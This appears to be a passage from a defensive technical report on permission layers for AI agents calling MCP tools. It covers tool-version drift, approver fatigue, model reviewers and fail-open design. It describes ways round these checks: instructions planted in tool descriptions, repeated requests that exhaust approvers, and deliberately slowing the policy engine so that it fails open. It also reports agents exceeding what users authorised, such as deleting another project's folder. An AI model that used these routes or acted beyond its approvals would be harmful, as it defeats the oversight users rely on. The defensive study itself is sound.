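| Approve the whole release | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed, all public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 3 |

Exact pinning here ties a call to one server version, rather than an approval to one tool definition. It was safe but blocked three harmless calls. Blanket approval let those calls through but also produced three requests for public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch separated the two kinds of call. The test covers only one change of default, with each kind of call repeated three times, so it illustrates the rule but gives little indication of how much work the system would save in practice.

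A second experiment tested the ban on late additions. When the application had recorded version 1.5.0 as a successor at the time the call was formed, 1.5.0 executed the call in all three trials after 1.4.0 retired. When the same certificate arrived after the call was formed, that call never ran, but a newly written call ran in all three trials.

Switching to the successor before the original has fully retired could carry out the same action twice. The researchers built a simpler fallback that switched whenever the route to the original disappeared. It switched in all 20 trials in which the original still had a call in progress. Formation-consistent dispatch, which waits for full retirement, refused all 20.

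Kim and Kang tested their four profiles on 32 official releases, eight for each server in the earlier table. The profiles handled 29 without any release-specific change. The other three were DBHub releases in which the developers had moved the relevant code between modules, and the system referred these releases to a reviewer. For GitHub and Azure, the researchers fixed the profiles before looking at the source code of the 16 test releases, which makes that part of the result more convincing. But they chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so the overall result doesn't predict how often profiles would need repair in general use.

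### What formation-consistent dispatch requires

The operator has to trust the application that stores the calls, the gateway and its database, the clock used to determine expiry, and the final check before a call takes effect. Formation-consistent dispatch doesn't depend on the software that routes calls or starts and stops servers, but it does rely on the people who write the profiles and decide what identifies a version. If they leave out a feature flag that controls default visibility, somebody can change the flag without creating a new version, and Change D goes unnoticed again.

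Most of the maintenance is in the profiles. Each covers one path through one tool's code, and the researchers needed separate analysers for Python, JavaScript, Go and C#. They also added a guard that compares the functions called in the reviewed code with an approved list. The guard rejected all 12 file, network and process calls that they inserted as a test, but it doesn't detect changes in how the code uses functions already on the list. Those changes still have to be detected through the profile. The operator must also register every relevant configuration change and keep old versions running while calls to them are waiting.

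The checks took less than a millisecond on one machine. On three cloud machines with a shared registry, they added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 calls at once, this setup handled 63% as many requests as it did without protection. If the registry is unavailable, the gateway refuses new calls.

These requirements suit an organisation that runs its own MCP servers and can read their source code. For `share_file`, the storage company would have to operate the system, because customers cannot verify which program is running behind the company's address. Formation-consistent dispatch also does not establish that a new release is free of malicious code. If a reviewer had registered `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 without noticing the extra line, the system would have treated that release as the original version for new calls and sent them to it.

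An operator can choose not to support successor versions. The gateway then needs no profiles or certificates, and it refuses any call whose original version is no longer available. If few calls are pending at any time, asking for a new approval will probably be less work than maintaining profiles.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose a broader model in which every permission describes effects, such as data disclosed or money spent. The system would recheck a tool's declared effects whenever its version changed. Their proof that this prevents unauthorised effects assumes that the declarations are true, so reviewers would still have much the same work. They have not measured a deployed system.

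### Explicit values for arguments that matter

A much simpler defence is to require an explicit value for every authority-bearing argument, as the per-call check already does for `public`. In the KAIST tests, both versions of GitHub's server requested a private repository when given `"private": true`, so the result was the same even when the load balancer sent the call to the wrong version.

The Azure case is harder because the older release has no code for the network-access argument and always turns public access on. An explicit instruction to turn it off might therefore have no effect, and the study's verifier does not certify such a call. The layer has to confirm that the version executing the call supports the argument.

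Explicit values also don't ensure that the right version executes the call. In a trial where the model had instructions to write safe values, nine of 16 completed calls reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had read. The values protected those calls from a changed default, but not from other differences between the releases. Explicit values would not have helped with the dangerous Git and DBHub calls, which had no missing value to fill in, or with `postmark-mcp`, which added its extra recipient after the call arrived.

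### Limits at the service itself

Many MCP servers use a credential to act on another service. If the credential has limited permissions, the service can refuse an action even when the MCP server's own check fails. DBHub's read-only mode failed because it relied on DBHub's own check of which statements were safe. A read-only database account would have stopped the write, as would a read-only file for a database such as SQLite.

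Surapani and colleagues explain the risk of broad credentials through the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something the requester has no right to do. An MCP server with an administrator's credential can become such an intermediary after any change to its code.

Some services also have account-wide settings. GitHub's *API changes to support internal repository visibility* (2019) describes settings that control whether an organisation's members may create public, private or internal repositories. If an organisation forbids public repositories, GitHub should refuse the request from version 1.3.0, and the agent will get an error instead of a public repository. The setting does not cover repositories in members' personal accounts.

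Credentials are often too coarse to enforce the rule an operator has in mind. In an example from Wei and Xiong, a policy to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail. Such a credential would also have allowed the blind copies from `postmark-mcp`.

For `share_file`, the operator should look for an account setting that forbids public links. The setting will help against Change D only if the storage service enforces it separately from the MCP server.

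### Confining the server

Operators can also limit what a server's program can reach on the machine where it runs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs each local MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular directories and web addresses, and the container blocks everything else.

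AgentBound blocked nine attacks in tests with malicious servers. In one attack, a maps server replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the container refused the connection. The attack changed the server's behaviour but not its schema, and AgentBound could stop it without detecting the code change.

The container could not stop attacks that stayed within the permitted access. In one test, a tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. A different, legitimate tool would then carry out the transfers, so the container had nothing to block. A blind copy sent through an email provider's normal address or a public repository created through GitHub's API would probably pass for the same reason. Confinement therefore works best against a server that starts reading unrelated files or contacting a new host.

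The permission checks add less than a millisecond per operation on average, plus a few tenths of a second when the server starts. Writing the manifests takes more effort, though a language model can draft them. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and of the 21 who gave a definite verdict, 17 accepted the draft as correct. Most developers never replied, so the true accuracy could be different.

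The operator still has to trust the container software and the Linux kernel. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it turns on the network limits, so those limits don't apply to code that runs during installation. An operator can confine only servers that run on its own machines, so it can't confine the storage company's server.

### Behavioural tests at each release

The remaining option is to call the tool and see what it does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test calls, later repeats some of those calls, and compares the results, ignoring details that normally vary, such as timestamps.

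They also repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the servers' versions. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended pages from AWS's documentation. The other three changed their error messages after a reinstallation, because they could use either of two major versions of a library they depended on. None of the changes looked malicious. An operator who wants a fixed version to stay the same also has to fix the versions of its dependencies, and should expect some alarms from harmless changes.

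In a test with an agent, altered tools gave it wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks. With behavioural checks in place, the number fell to nine. The benchmark scored every task as completed in both conditions, so an operator who watched only for failed tasks would have missed the problem. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never reached the changed behaviour. One worked on stored data, and its test calls queried data they had never created.

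Tests of this kind also miss effects that do not appear in the response. `postmark-mcp` could report a sent email exactly as before while sending its secret copy. A success message from `share_file` does not show whether the file is public, so the test should share a dummy file without setting `public`, then try to open the link from a browser that is not logged in. An email test should use an account whose outgoing messages the operator can inspect in full, including blind copies.

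For a remote service, the tests have to run on a schedule, and a change can go unnoticed until the next run. Chen and colleagues used up to 512 test calls for a full check, which can take minutes on a slow remote tool. They restrict the calls to read-only tools or a sandbox, since a test could otherwise send real messages or delete real files.

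## What repeated approval requests cost the people who answer them

Schema comparisons, per-call checks and behavioural tests can all produce approval requests. If the requests come too often, the person answering them may start approving them without reading, or turn the permission layer off. A strict layer could then stop fewer dangerous changes than a lax one.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the share of dangerous changes for which the layer requests approval, *c* the chance that a person refuses such a request, and *u* the share of users who keep the layer switched on. People then stop *u* × *q* × *c* of the dangerous changes. A stricter rule raises *q*, but the extra requests may lower *c* and *u*. Suppose everyone keeps the layer on, so *u* = 1. If the layer requests approval for every dangerous change and tired approvers refuse 5% of those requests, they stop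 5% of the changes. If it requests approval for only half of them and fresher approvers refuse 17%, they stop 8.5%. Both refusal rates come from an experiment by Anthropic, described below.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewer fatigue for coding agents. In the simulation, safety first rises as the system requests approval more often, then falls as the reviewer tires. The simulation covers 125 actions and uses language models in place of human reviewers, so it shows that too many requests could in principle reduce safety, but it can't show how many are too many.

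The formula applies only to approval requests. A layer can also refuse a call without asking anyone, for example when a call to `share_file` includes an unapproved `notify_url`. Such a refusal takes none of the approver's attention, but the lost work may still lead somebody to turn the layer off.

### How people answer agents' permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

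Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

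The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the result while promoting an alternative to manual approval. Even so, 13.6% is too low for an operator to treat approval clicks as reliable protection.

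Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have evidently moved from approving each action to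 watching the agent and stepping in. Stepping in works for an edit they can undo, but not for a message that the storage company's server has already sent to an unknown address.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). The collection includes only harm and known flaws, so it doesn't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

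People read some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about these requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are. If they are roughly right, people are more likely to read a rare, unexpected request properly than the fiftieth routine one of the day.

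Research on phones and browsers found much the same before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues describe studies of Android permissions in which users paid limited attention and understood little, and research by others in which people noticed a security warning less after seeing it repeatedly. But other studies found that phone users' preferences depended on the context in which an app requested access, and that the design of a browser warning affected how people responded to it.

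Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, for the participant to decide. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

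| Group | Requests per person | Share of requests approved when the action went beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model screened actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who received the most requests were the strictest. The comparison with the last group is imperfect because its members saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules had sent back to them. The study also took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over weeks. Still, the results suggest that cutting requests from 18 to 10 is not enough to make people refuse more of the bad ones.

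### How many requests ten servers would cause

The counts from Ameur and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a changed tool would need a new approval. They cover 39 servers over 21 months, or 819 server-months, so the 645 requests under SchemaCaps without labels average about 0.8 per server per month. The table extends this rate to a user with ten servers.

| Rule | Requests per server per month | Ten servers | Ten servers, counting new tools |
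|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaCaps, no labels | 0.8 | 8 | 19 |
| Pin the input schema | 1.5 | 15 | 26 |
| Pin the whole definition | 2.4 | 24 | 36 |

The first two columns of figures leave out the 907 tools that owners added. The researchers also sampled at most 20 releases per server. Several edits to a tool between two sampled releases count as one change, so a user who installs every release could get more requests than the figures include.

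The number of requests varies widely around this average, depending on the server. The official reference servers account for only 40 of the 645 requests, and 15 popular third-party servers for the other 605. Again excluding new tools, a user with ten servers like those 15 would get about 19 requests a month under SchemaCaps, 35 if the layer pinned the input schema, and 60 if it pinned the whole definition.

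Ameur and colleagues concede that "645 questions in 21 months still invite rubber-stamping", although only somebody who ran all 39 servers would see that many. Anthropic estimates that developers using Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Eight more requests a month, or even 60, would add little to that number. The greater danger is that approvers have already learned to click "yes" on the other prompts and do the same when a tool changes.

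### What a request should show

A request about a changed tool should therefore look different from an ordinary permission prompt and state the change in plain words. Many existing prompts show only a command. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex prompts the user to approve a shell script of several commands. Most of them are checks, and the script's only effect is to replace one word in one file.

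Suppose the layer keeps `share_file` available on its old terms after Change A and asks only when the agent first tries to use `notify_url`. The request could look like this:

```text
THE TOOL share_file HAS CHANGED SINCE 4 NOVEMBER

New:        The agent can now supply a web address (notify_url).
This call:  https://hooks.unknown.example/in
File:       f-2081, shared with ana@example.com

The tool owner's explanation (not verified):
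            "Sends a message about the share to this address."

1. Refuse notify_url and keep share_file as approved  (default)
2. Allow notify_url for addresses at example.com only
3. Allow notify_url for any address
4. Stop using share_file
```

The layer writes the upper part of the request from its own records and the pending call. It keeps the owner's explanation separate because the explanation may be false. If the approver closes the window or never answers, the first choice applies. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission system distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, so the request offers both the first and the last choice.

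The middle choices limit how far an approval extends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tests such choices with ConLeash, software that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. For example, ConLeash offers to allow searches only within the current folder, and prompts the user again when a call goes outside it. Of the 16 participants, 13 said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. They chose a lasting but limited approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for "Always Allow" on the whole tool with an ordinary prompt. Under ConLeash, earlier approvals then covered 41.9% of calls without a new request. The study is small and doesn't show that people read the choices more carefully, but a careless click on a limited option permits less than one on "Always Allow".

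A one-line summary in plain words is less precise than a schema. It cannot describe a schema in which one argument is valid only alongside another, so the approver needs a way to open the old and new definitions side by side. Fixed phrases such as "new argument", "now accepts a list" or "may now be left out" are safer than a summary written by a model, which might get the change wrong or follow instructions hidden in the tool's description. The layer can choose among these phrases using its schema comparison. It should also report when an owner has withdrawn a tool's read-only label. According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client yet shows such labels in its approval prompts.

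### Ways to send fewer requests

Sandboxing an agent can remove the need for many permission prompts. It cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). That figure does not apply to MCP tools. The built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*. A user can put the whole application in a container, but that doesn't limit what a remote service does with the calls it receives.

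SchemaCaps asks only about changes that widen a tool, which also reduces the number of requests, but nobody reviews the changes it skips. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) measures a similar trade-off with simulated approvers who tire as prompts accumulate. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31, and most of that (0.25) came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt.

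An attacker can also exploit fatigue by triggering repeated requests until the approver gives in. In the same simulations, this always worked when the system had no limit on repeated requests, and worked 45% to 60% of the time when it had one. Once a permission layer reaches its request limit, it has to refuse the remaining calls, because allowing them would let the attack succeed.

Marking arguments as harmless in advance removes more requests. With labels guessed from field names, SchemaCaps would send a user with ten servers about five requests a month instead of eight, but such guesses are unreliable. Labels written by hand should be more accurate, though nobody has measured how many requests they would prevent. A wrong label silently removes the protection, as does a correct label that goes out of date because the server starts using the argument differently.

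Perhaps few people are willing to settle such questions in advance. Participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for 81% of their standing rules. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, 23 of 35 chose "ask". Organisations put off the work too. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The best time to label arguments is probably the first approval, when somebody has to read the definition anyway.

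Grouping requests by release would reduce the number of requests more than any choice of rule. The sample contains 228 pairs of successive releases from third-party servers. If each new release caused at most one request, pinning the whole definition would produce at most 228 requests for those servers, compared with 1,895 without grouping. Adding the 109 for official servers gives at most 337, or about four a month for a user with ten servers. That is half as many as SchemaCaps sends without grouping, and it includes requests caused by reworded descriptions.

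But each grouped request is longer. Those 1,895 changes average more than eight per release, and an approver could miss one dangerous argument among several reworded descriptions. The layer should list new or widened authority-bearing arguments first and let the approver accept some changes and refuse others. A single "accept all" button would lose much of the benefit of detecting each change.

Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, groups decisions differently, holding back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end of a session. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts and needed less user involvement. YoloFS still prompts the user immediately before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak. Most calls to outside services can't be undone either. A permission layer can delay a call to `share_file`, but once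 the server has sent the message, the user can't recall it in a later review.

An administrator can answer once for everybody. If 200 employees use the same ten servers, together they would make about 1,600 decisions a month under SchemaCaps, while an administrator would make eight. The administrator also has more time to read a definition than an employee in the middle of a task, but doesn't know what each agent is being used for and so can't judge whether a particular address makes sense. Work that needs the new argument has to wait for the administrator's answer. A sensible division is for the administrator to decide which terms the organisation accepts, such as notifications to its own domain, and for the user to decide about individual calls within those terms.

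Finally, a model can judge routine cases. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several of its plans, uses a model to review the riskier calls in place of the user. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither can mislead it. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

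Consent is the central issue when a tool changes. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 285 of them through. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated this as an ordinary local file operation. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and does not track the limits of earlier approvals. It may also treat a call with a new `notify_url` as ordinary.

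A model's judgement should therefore supplement the comparison with the approved schema. The operator could let the model refuse calls or put urgent requests first, but not approve a new value for an authority-bearing argument. Even this limited role makes decisions harder to predict and explain. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and model review they have little control over. Better screening also doesn't correct careless approval. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every action that went too far to people, who still approved 46.1% of them.

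An operator can test whether approvers still review requests carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. Similarly, a permission layer can occasionally send a fake request for a plainly unacceptable change, such as an argument that copies every shared file to an outside address. The layer must discard the answer so that an approval has no effect. If approvers often accept these requests, the operator should have the layer refuse such changes outright instead of asking.

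## What refusals cost in lost service, and how to keep work going

When a permission layer refuses a call, the work that needed the call stops. Refusing one call to `share_file` may waste only a few minutes, but a check that every request has to pass can stop work across a whole company. The best argument for letting checks fail open comes from companies where this happened.

### Outages that started in a check

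Every request to a Google Cloud API goes through Service Control, which checks the caller's authorization and quota (the limit on how much a customer may use). On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The release revealed no problem because the code could not run until a policy triggered it. On 12 June an automated update introduced such a policy with some fields blank, and copies reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report.

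Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and other office software. Engineers restored most regions by bypassing the quota check. Google then promised to isolate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open, so that the system can still serve requests when one check breaks.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its modules scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file of traits that a database query produces every few minutes. That morning Cloudflare changed the database's permissions, and the same query began to return duplicate rows. The file then exceeded the module's limit of 200 traits, and the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy software crashed. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages,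 and Cloudflare (2025) reports that core traffic was largely flowing again about three hours later. Nobody had edited the query or the program that read the file, but the database they depended on had changed, as a tool can change while the permission layer that depends on it stays the same.

On 5 December Cloudflare had a second outage, which for 25 minutes affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic. Staff had turned off some internal test rules with a kill switch that nobody had used on that type of rule before. The rules module then looked for an object that the skipped rule would have created, and crashed when it wasn't there. Cloudflare (2025) blames "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and plans to replace it, so that if a configuration file is corrupt, the software will fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without a score.

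AI services have had such outages too. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted the safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models share, and customers got errors for almost two hours. Google reversed the change and promised stricter release validation and better alerts. It did not list letting requests skip the filter as a remedy.

Strict checks can also delay improvements. Some middleboxes, which are devices that inspect traffic between a browser and a website, blocked version 1.3 of the encryption protocol TLS. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that the new version had dropped a few obsolete fields that some middleboxes required. In a trial in February 2017, 98.3% of Chrome's connections to Gmail succeeded with TLS 1.2 but only 92.3% with TLS 1.3. More than a year after Cloudflare's servers began to offer TLS 1.3, no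 major browser had turned it on by default.

Middleboxes had delayed the new protocol, but they let it through once its designers put the old fields back and made it look like the old version. In Chrome's tests, the modified protocol succeeded slightly more often than TLS 1.2. Cloudflare later reported that after Chrome and Firefox turned it on, its share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% to between 5% and 6% within months.

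### A check that refuses and a check that crashes

In the Google and Cloudflare crashes, requests failed because the program that checked them had stopped working, not because a rule refused them. These failures are a good reason to keep one fault from stopping unrelated work, but a much weaker reason to permit a call that a working check could not approve. If Service Control had treated the blank fields as an error in one policy, it could have kept applying the others.

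The `handle` procedure described earlier limits each error to the tool it affects. If the approval record for `share_file` is unreadable, the layer refuses calls to `share_file` but continues to handle calls to other tools. A layer that loads every record at startup and stops at the first bad one loses this protection, so the layer should read each record separately and suspend only the tools whose records fail to load.

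The right response also depends on what the check protects. If Google skips a quota check for an hour, some customers may use more than their share, and if Cloudflare skips bot scoring, some unwanted bots get through. But if Access, Cloudflare's login service, had failed open during the November outage, anyone could have reached the applications behind it. Access failed closed, so most people who tried to log in got an error page and did not reach the application.

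In November, Cloudflare's older proxy software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. The score was meaningless, but customers' rules against bots worked as written and blocked large numbers of genuine visitors. A permission layer should therefore keep "no answer" separate from every value a policy can test, just as it keeps a missing argument separate from `false`.

### A threshold for refusing

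Suppose a call reaches the layer and the layer cannot decide it. Let *p* be the chance that the call is unauthorized, *h* the harm of permitting an unauthorized call, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Permitting the call then costs *ph* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Refusing is cheaper when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

The two kinds of mistake here have different costs, which is a simple case of the problem that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) analyses.

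Suppose a wrongly refused call costs $5 of somebody's time. If permitting an unauthorized call would also cost $5, the permission layer should refuse only when the probability that the call is unauthorized is above 50%. That threshold falls to about 1% if the harm is $500, and to about 0.1% if it is $5,000.

In practice, a threshold of 0.1% means refusing almost every undecidable call, because an operator can rarely show that *p* is so low. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 undecidable calls in a row that all turned out to be legitimate, and few operators will have that much data for one tool.

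The value of *p* depends on why the layer can't decide. In normal operation, an undecidable call is unusual. It may contain a new argument, or the tool may have changed, and either makes an unauthorized effect more likely. When the policy service is down, every call is undecidable, including routine ones, so *p* may be very small. Google's plan to skip a broken quota check is therefore compatible with refusing a call that contains an unapproved `notify_url`.

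The layer can also ask a person, but this can be riskier than refusing the call. Suppose *p* is 10%, *h* is $5,000, *c* is $5 and each request takes $2 of an approver's time. Permitting the call costs $500 on average, and refusing it costs $4.50. Asking costs $2 if the approver always answers correctly, but about $434 if the approver catches only 13.6% of unauthorized calls, the rate at which testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. With these numbers, asking is cheaper than refusing only if the approver catches more than 99.5% of unauthorized calls.

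### When the estimates mislead

The formula is most misleading when someone can cause the failure on purpose, as attackers could with an earlier change to TLS. Some faulty servers disconnected when a browser offered TLS 1.2, so most browsers retried with TLS 1.1, then 1.0, and finally the much older SSL 3.0. An attacker on the network could fake connection failures until the browser reached SSL 3.0, and Sullivan notes that the browser could not distinguish a faulty server from an attack. This mattered little until October 2014, when a researcher published POODLE, an attack that could reveal data encrypted with SSL 3.0. Very few connections normally used that version, but attackers could force many others to use it.

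An agent's permission layer could have the same weakness. If the layer permits calls whenever the policy engine takes too long, somebody who can plant instructions in a document might get the agent to send a huge argument that slows the engine down, followed by the call they want. Past time-outs may all have been accidents, but *p* is close to 1 for this call. A tool's owner could similarly publish a schema too complicated for the layer to compare. The layer should therefore never fail open on a failure that the agent, the tool's owner or an outsider can trigger, however low the estimate of *p*.

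Rare disasters can also make the average harm, *h*, hard to estimate. If one unauthorized call in 1,000 causes a loss of $5 million and the rest do no damage, *h* is $5,000. But the operator may see hundreds of harmless unauthorized calls first and conclude that *h* is close to zero.

The total cost of refusals also isn't always the number of refusals times the cost of each. A thousand refusals in one afternoon could make a company miss a deadline, which costs far more than 1,000 times $5. If the calls can run an hour later, the refusals may cost almost nothing. The people who set the threshold may feel the effects of refusals more than those of wrongly allowed calls. An operator notices every interrupted task, but when an agent sends customer data to the wrong address, the customers suffer most.

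### Ways to limit the loss

**The permission layer should suspend only the changed tool.** The servers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark have about ten tools each, so suspending a whole server over one changed definition would typically disable about nine other tools for no clear benefit. If the change adds an argument, the layer can often refuse only the calls that use it. The layer should suspend the whole server if the server's identity has changed or somebody has found malicious code in it, because any of its tools could then misbehave, even with an unchanged definition.

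**Operators can keep the last approved version running.** Cloudflare says it now does this with its own configuration, an approach it calls "fail stale". If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, the software fails open or closed, depending on the product. An operator can likewise keep running the old release of a server installed as a local package, unless that release has a known security flaw. A permission layer can also keep using its last good copy of the policy, up to the maximum age the operator has set.

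Updates to the layer need similar care. In all three crashes, a change reached machines everywhere before anyone had seen its effect on a few of them. Cloudflare now sends out most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. An operator can likewise give a new policy to a few agents first and watch the number of refusals. Permission withdrawals are an exception, because a gradual rollout would leave some agents with a permission that somebody has already decided to remove.

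While the policy service is down, the layer could let agents search and read but not send, share or delete. Agents can make progress on many tasks with reads alone. The operator has to choose the permitted tools in advance, because a server's own read-only label may be false. Reads can also leak data. When an agent fetches a web page, it can put private data into the address it requests, and the owner of that address will receive it. During an outage, the layer should therefore permit reads only from fixed sources, such as the company's own document store.

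If the policy service is likely to return soon, the layer can queue calls it can't decide on and check them from the start once the service is back. Each call needs an expiry time, since a message about a meeting in ten minutes is useless after an hour. The layer should also tell the agent that the call is waiting, or the agent may resend it and the action may happen twice.

Releasing the whole queue at once can cause a second outage. In Google's central US region, restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database and overloaded it, which extended recovery there to as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. Cloudflare's dashboard slowed down again in November when a backlog of login attempts arrived together. The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, in which each program doubles its wait after each failed attempt, plus or minus a random amount, so that the attempts spread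 out. Google attributed the overload partly to Service Control's lack of this backoff.

**Emergency access that expires** lets urgent work continue, which sometimes includes repairing the permission layer itself. In both Cloudflare outages, the company's security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Customers had a similar problem in November because the dashboard's login page depended on another Cloudflare product that was also down (Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025)). Cloudflare has since built backup authorization routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff.

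For an agent's tool, an emergency grant might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "share_file",
  "arguments": {
    "file_id": "f-2081",
    "recipient": "ana@example.com",
    "public": false
  },
  "max_calls": 1,
  "granted_by": "j.ortiz@example.com",
  "reason": "Policy service down; budget due at 16:00",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T16:00:00Z"
}
```

An emergency grant covers one call with exact values, so it is much narrower than a switch that turns off the permission layer. The layer must be able to verify the grant without the failed service and must log its use somewhere that is still working. Only a person should be able to issue a grant, through a channel the agent can't reach. The grant should replace only the unavailable check, so a local rule against public links would still apply. Somebody should read the log afterwards, since frequent emergency grants suggest that the normal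 rules are too strict or the policy service is too unreliable.

### What to put in a refusal message

An agent that gets only "permission denied" doesn't know whether to fix the call, wait or give up. A more useful message looks like this:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "executed": false,
  "code": "argument_not_approved",
  "argument": "notify_url",
  "approved_arguments": ["file_id", "recipient", "public"],
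  "retry": "after_correction",
  "message": "The approval for share_file does not cover notify_url. If the task does not need it, send the call again without it."
}
```

The `executed` field matters because an agent that is unsure whether the file was shared may try again or report the wrong result to the user. The right next step depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason | What the agent should do |
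|---|---|
| Wrong type or missing required argument | Correct the call and send it once more |
| Argument outside the approval | Send the call without it if the task allows, or ask the user |
| Policy forbids the action | Stop and tell the user |
| Tool suspended after a change | Do other work until somebody reviews the tool |
| Policy service unavailable | Wait for the time given in the message |

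The message should describe schema errors in detail but policy refusals only briefly. If the agent is following a planted instruction, a full list of permitted recipients would help it find one that works. The layer should write the message from its own records and leave out text from the tool's owner, which could contain instructions to the model. After a refusal, an agent may try another way to get the same result, so every tool that can produce that result needs the same rule.

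### Letting the model correct its own calls

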